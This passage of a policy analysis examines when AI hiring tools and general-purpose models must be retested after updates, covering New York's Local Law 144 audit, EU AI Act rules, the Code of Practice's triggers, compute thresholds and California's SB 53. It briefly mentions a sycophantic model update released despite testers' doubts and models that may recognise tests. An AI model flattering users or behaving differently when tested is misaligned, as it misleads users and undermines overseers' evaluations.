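In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations (*NYC Local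 Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but an audit would still miss a change made the week after it.

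### The same four changes under each scheme

The table applies the three approaches to changes in the CV tool. Under the first, the provider has an FDA-style plan. Under the second, the employer validates the tool as a bank would. Under the third, New York's audit is the only check.

| Change | Plan approved in advance | Continuing validation | Annual bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse applicants arrive and the tool stays the same | New tests only if the plan makes drift a trigger | Outcome checks can reveal the higher error rate, after a delay | Visible only if the gap between audited groups changes |
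| The provider replaces the language model | Tests against fixed limits before release | New validation if the change is material | No test until the next audit |
| Errors move to a different group and overall accuracy stays the same | Tests by group can reveal it | Results of overrides may reveal it | Visible only for sex, race and ethnicity |
| Six updates each lose half a point of accuracy | Comparison with the original version reveals the total | Outcome checks may reveal the total | The audit does not measure accuracy |

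Advance approval handles updates best, because it forces a test before anyone uses the new version. It handles drift poorly unless the manufacturer chooses to include drift. Continuing validation covers both updates and drift, but it needs outcome data, which lenders have and employers mostly lack. Audits on a fixed schedule are the weakest test of any particular change, but they don't require anyone to notice a change or decide whether it is important, so they would still catch a provider that had misclassified every update as minor.

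The CV tool's provider could combine a change control plan with a yearly retest, but neither would test the recruiters. Employers could record each override, as banks do, along with the version of the tool. If recruiters override 12% of the tool's recommendations before an update and 4% after it, either the tool has improved or the recruiters are checking less. The employer could find out which by having a second recruiter read a random sample of the applications without seeing the scores.

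## Re-evaluation rules for general-purpose models

The CV tool's provider can plan its own updates and retest the tool every year, but the developer of the language model inside it decides when that model changes. A separate chapter of the AI Act covers such developers, and its rules began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office handles these models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, commission independent evaluations, require mitigations and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Mondaq, 2026). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

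The high-risk rules for hiring tools start in December 2027, sixteen months after enforcement began for general-purpose models. Until then, the AI Office can fine a developer over its model, but a hiring tool built on that model needs no conformity assessment.

### A model without a baseline

The test for a substantial modification compares a changed system with its initial conformity assessment, which covered a stated purpose. A general-purpose model has no such assessment and no single purpose, so Schnurr concludes in a CERRE paper that the test does not apply to general-purpose AI in the same way.

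Schnurr gives the example of a chat assistant whose developer adds the ability to plan and use outside tools. Suppose an HR department has been using the assistant to summarise CVs, and after the update it starts writing to candidates as part of a larger task. The assistant may now be doing high-risk work, although nobody decided to use it for that. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c), the rule on giving a system a high-risk purpose, fits poorly when the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour.

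The CV tool has a baseline because its provider tested the whole tool in 2028. But the language model's developer never assessed the model for hiring. The developer can test an update carefully and correctly find none of the dangers it was looking for, and the update can still make the recruiters' guidance false.

It is also hard to tell when an updated model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first phase that gives it its general abilities. Anything the developer does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning and compression, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission can therefore treat two versions with different names and behaviour as one model. The developer must keep the model's risk assessment and documentation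 up to date throughout its lifecycle, but an update does not restart the process. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The triggers in the Code of Practice

The most detailed rules on retesting are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code.

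Before releasing such a model, a signatory carries out a full assessment. It identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then gives the AI Office a Model Report, in which it must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The table lists what happens after release.

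| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines the explanation | Full assessment and updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else materially undermines the explanation, such as a serious incident | Full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time after learning of it |
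| Neither has happened, but the model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| The model reaches a trigger point that the developer has set | Lighter tests | At that point |
| The developer has confirmed an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |

The Code gives examples of reasons to update the report, including further training, access to more tools, more computing power per answer, and new uses of the model. Another is any development that casts doubt on whether test results carry over to real use, which could include evidence that a model recognises tests. The Code does not set a numerical threshold for "materially", so the developer first judges whether an update needs a full assessment.

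A developer only needs to run lighter tests at the trigger points. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or number of users, but must justify its choice in a document called a framework. The tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards of rigour, but if the results are worrying, the developer must look more closely. Even in a full assessment, it can reuse the parts of an earlier one that still hold.

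The six-month update is unnecessary if the model has not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month. It is also unnecessary if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk. The reference must have passed a full assessment or have reached the market before the chapter's publication, and the developer must know it well. A new model then qualifies for a particular risk under three conditions:

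- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The developer knows of no difference between the two that could materially increase the risk.

A qualifying model does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the testing it skipped.

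In this definition, "safer" mostly means no more capable of causing a catastrophe. Two versions could score equally on biology and hacking benchmarks and still rank the same CVs very differently. The definition also lets the developer disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and it does not require the reference model to be the oldest one. A developer could apparently compare each version with the one before it, so small increases could add up unnoticed, as the six small losses of accuracy did in the CV tool.

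CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but the chapter does so for a limited set of dangers. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights and discrimination when they look for further systemic risks. But a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, so slightly lower scores for older applicants in a new version would probably not count as one.

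### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other.

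Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than one third of the original model's training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so comparing the amounts of data is enough. Suppose the CV tool's provider fine-tunes an open model on 10,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 60 million tokens. If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, the provider has used about 0.0004% of the original compute. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach one third.

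The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold spares most companies that adapt a model. A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own modification, but if the original model carries systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

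It is unclear whether several modifications count together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidelines do not address modifications that reach the one-third threshold only in total. It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface and never holds the weights. The guidelines leave this to a case-by-case assessment in which control of the weights may be important.

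The threshold determines only who is responsible for the *model*. The CV tool needs a new conformity assessment if it has been substantially modified, and the definition of substantial modification has no compute threshold. Fine-tuning that used 0.0004% of the original compute could change the tool's error rates for some groups of applicants and invalidate the 2028 evidence. The tool's provider would then need a new assessment, even though it had not become the provider of a model.

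### California's law and the companies' own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to more powerful models. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the governor signed it on 29 September 2025, that it took effect in January 2026 and that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law does not cover a model trained with less, however capable it is.

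The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later trains it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ brings the model under the law. The EU guidelines have no comparable rule for adding up the compute used by downstream modifiers.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The provider of a CV tool in Germany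 could read the public report and learn that a new version exists, but would probably learn nothing about how that version handles CVs.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in a published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Three earlier frameworks drew such lines for safety testing in different ways:

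- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.
- Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed at new tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.
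- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gave no number. It covered every new frontier model that the company planned to release, significant changes in how it deployed an existing one, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

The companies write these triggers and can replace them, so the figures may no longer apply in late 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A provider relying on a developer's trigger has to check the current edition each time. A trigger based on accumulated progress catches many small changes that add up to a large one, which a separate check of each update could miss.

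### Triggers and the pace of release

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for preparing, running and analysing most evaluations of a systemic risk. Four such periods in a row would take at least 80 business days, but a developer that releases four new models in seven weeks has 35. To keep this pace, it has to test several models at once, reuse parts of earlier assessments or show that a new model is similarly safe, all of which the Code allows.

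The Code's six-month deadline and the three-month interval in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework are both longer than the whole series of releases, so calendar-based triggers have little effect at this speed. Re-evaluation depends almost entirely on how the developer judges each new version.

It can also be unclear when a version has been released. Besides running A/B tests, developers try out new versions on public comparison sites and in private previews for selected customers. Article 60 gives high-risk systems a regulated route for such trials, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. If a trial counts as placing the version on the market, the developer should finish the full assessment before the trial begins.

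Testing protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary until a new assessment finds the risks acceptable.

The developer writes the criteria for "acceptable" and decides whether a model meets them, although outside evaluators usually take part in the tests. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, and it is uncertain whether a developer would treat such flattery as a systemic risk under the Code. A version that behaved well but scored CVs differently from the previous one could easily pass the assessment.

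### One update, from the developer to the recruiter

Suppose the developer replaces the dated version that the CV tool uses in June 2029. The successor is better at most tasks but gives higher scores to longer CVs, which puts warehouse applicants at a disadvantage. The table shows how the update moves through the supply chain.

| Step | What the rules require | What they do not expressly require |
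|---|---|---|
| The developer tests the new version | An assessment of systemic risks, if the model is in that class | Any test on CVs |
| The developer reports to the AI Office | Access to an updated report, if the change calls for one | A copy for the tool's provider |
| The developer informs the tool's provider | Up-to-date documentation of the model | Advance notice, or a list of changed behaviour |
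| The tool's provider retests the tool | A new assessment, if the change is substantial | An announcement to employers |
| The employer prepares the recruiter | The necessary competence and training | A briefing on the new version |

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's developer to provide documentation to the tool's provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers must make this documentation available proactively and keep it current throughout the model's life. A provider could argue that a developer breaches this duty if it changes a model without updating the documentation. But the developer can make that update on its website without notifying anyone. The required contents, as noted earlier, do not include the model's version or a history of changes.

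Developers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty to give documentation to providers that use their models if they meet certain conditions, including publishing the weights. These providers may therefore get no documentation, but they can keep their own copy of the weights and decide when to switch to a new version.

The model's developer could notify the CV tool's provider of changes to the model through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them. The agreement has to cover the information the provider needs to comply with the Act, which arguably includes notice of changes, since the provider has to decide whether each one is a substantial modification. For the same reason, the agreement should cover the date of each change, known differences in behaviour and output format, and a period in which both versions are available.

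Thirty days' notice is too short if the provider needs two weeks to retest the tool and a week to rewrite the instructions, and employers then need two weeks to brief their recruiters. Sixty days would leave more than three weeks to spare.

Article 25(4) has weaknesses as a way to get information from model developers. A small hiring company that rents a model on standard terms can hardly negotiate its own clause, and those terms may also forbid high-risk uses. Under Article 25(2), an original provider that clearly rules out converting its system into a high-risk one does not have to help a company that converts it anyway. Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) contains no such exception, so it is unclear whether a developer that bans high-risk uses still owes information to the maker of a CV tool.

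The agreement also does not include the employer, which needs its own contract with the tool's provider to receive the same notice. Contracts between companies do not ensure that the notice reaches the recruiter, who might see only that the rankings look a little different.

### Light rules and their critics

Schnurr argues that frequent updates are a normal part of building AI systems. This applies even more to models, because a developer updates one model for thousands of customers. A developer that sells access through an interface sees little of what each customer does with the model and cannot test every use. The Commission considers that a high threshold for modifiers supports innovation, since companies can build on existing models without documenting them from scratch. The Code similarly matches the depth of an assessment to the risk and avoids duplicate work.

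These are good reasons not to require a full assessment for each small update, but it is hard to tell which updates are small. Compute measures how much training a company did, which is a poor guide to which answers changed. Xu and Wu found that an upgrade can raise average scores and still make some answers reliably worse, and Fraser and colleagues made small models less safe by fine-tuning them on harmless material. Such changes could matter to an overseer even if the training behind them was far below the Commission's one-third threshold.

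This evidence supports wider notice of model changes more than wider testing by developers. A developer can announce that a model will change on 1 July without knowing that a customer uses it to screen CVs, and the announcement takes very little effort. The customer, who knows the use, can then run the relevant tests. Too many notices would overwhelm recruiters, as Ferrario and Hatherley warn, but the provider's engineers can filter them and pass on only the changes that affect how to read a ranking.

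The AI Office could move in this direction without new legislation. Schnurr recommends that the Office clarify who along the supply chain must notify whom. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also allows the Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms for Article 25(4) agreements. Those terms could include a minimum notice period for any change to an AI model that customers have built into a high-risk system.
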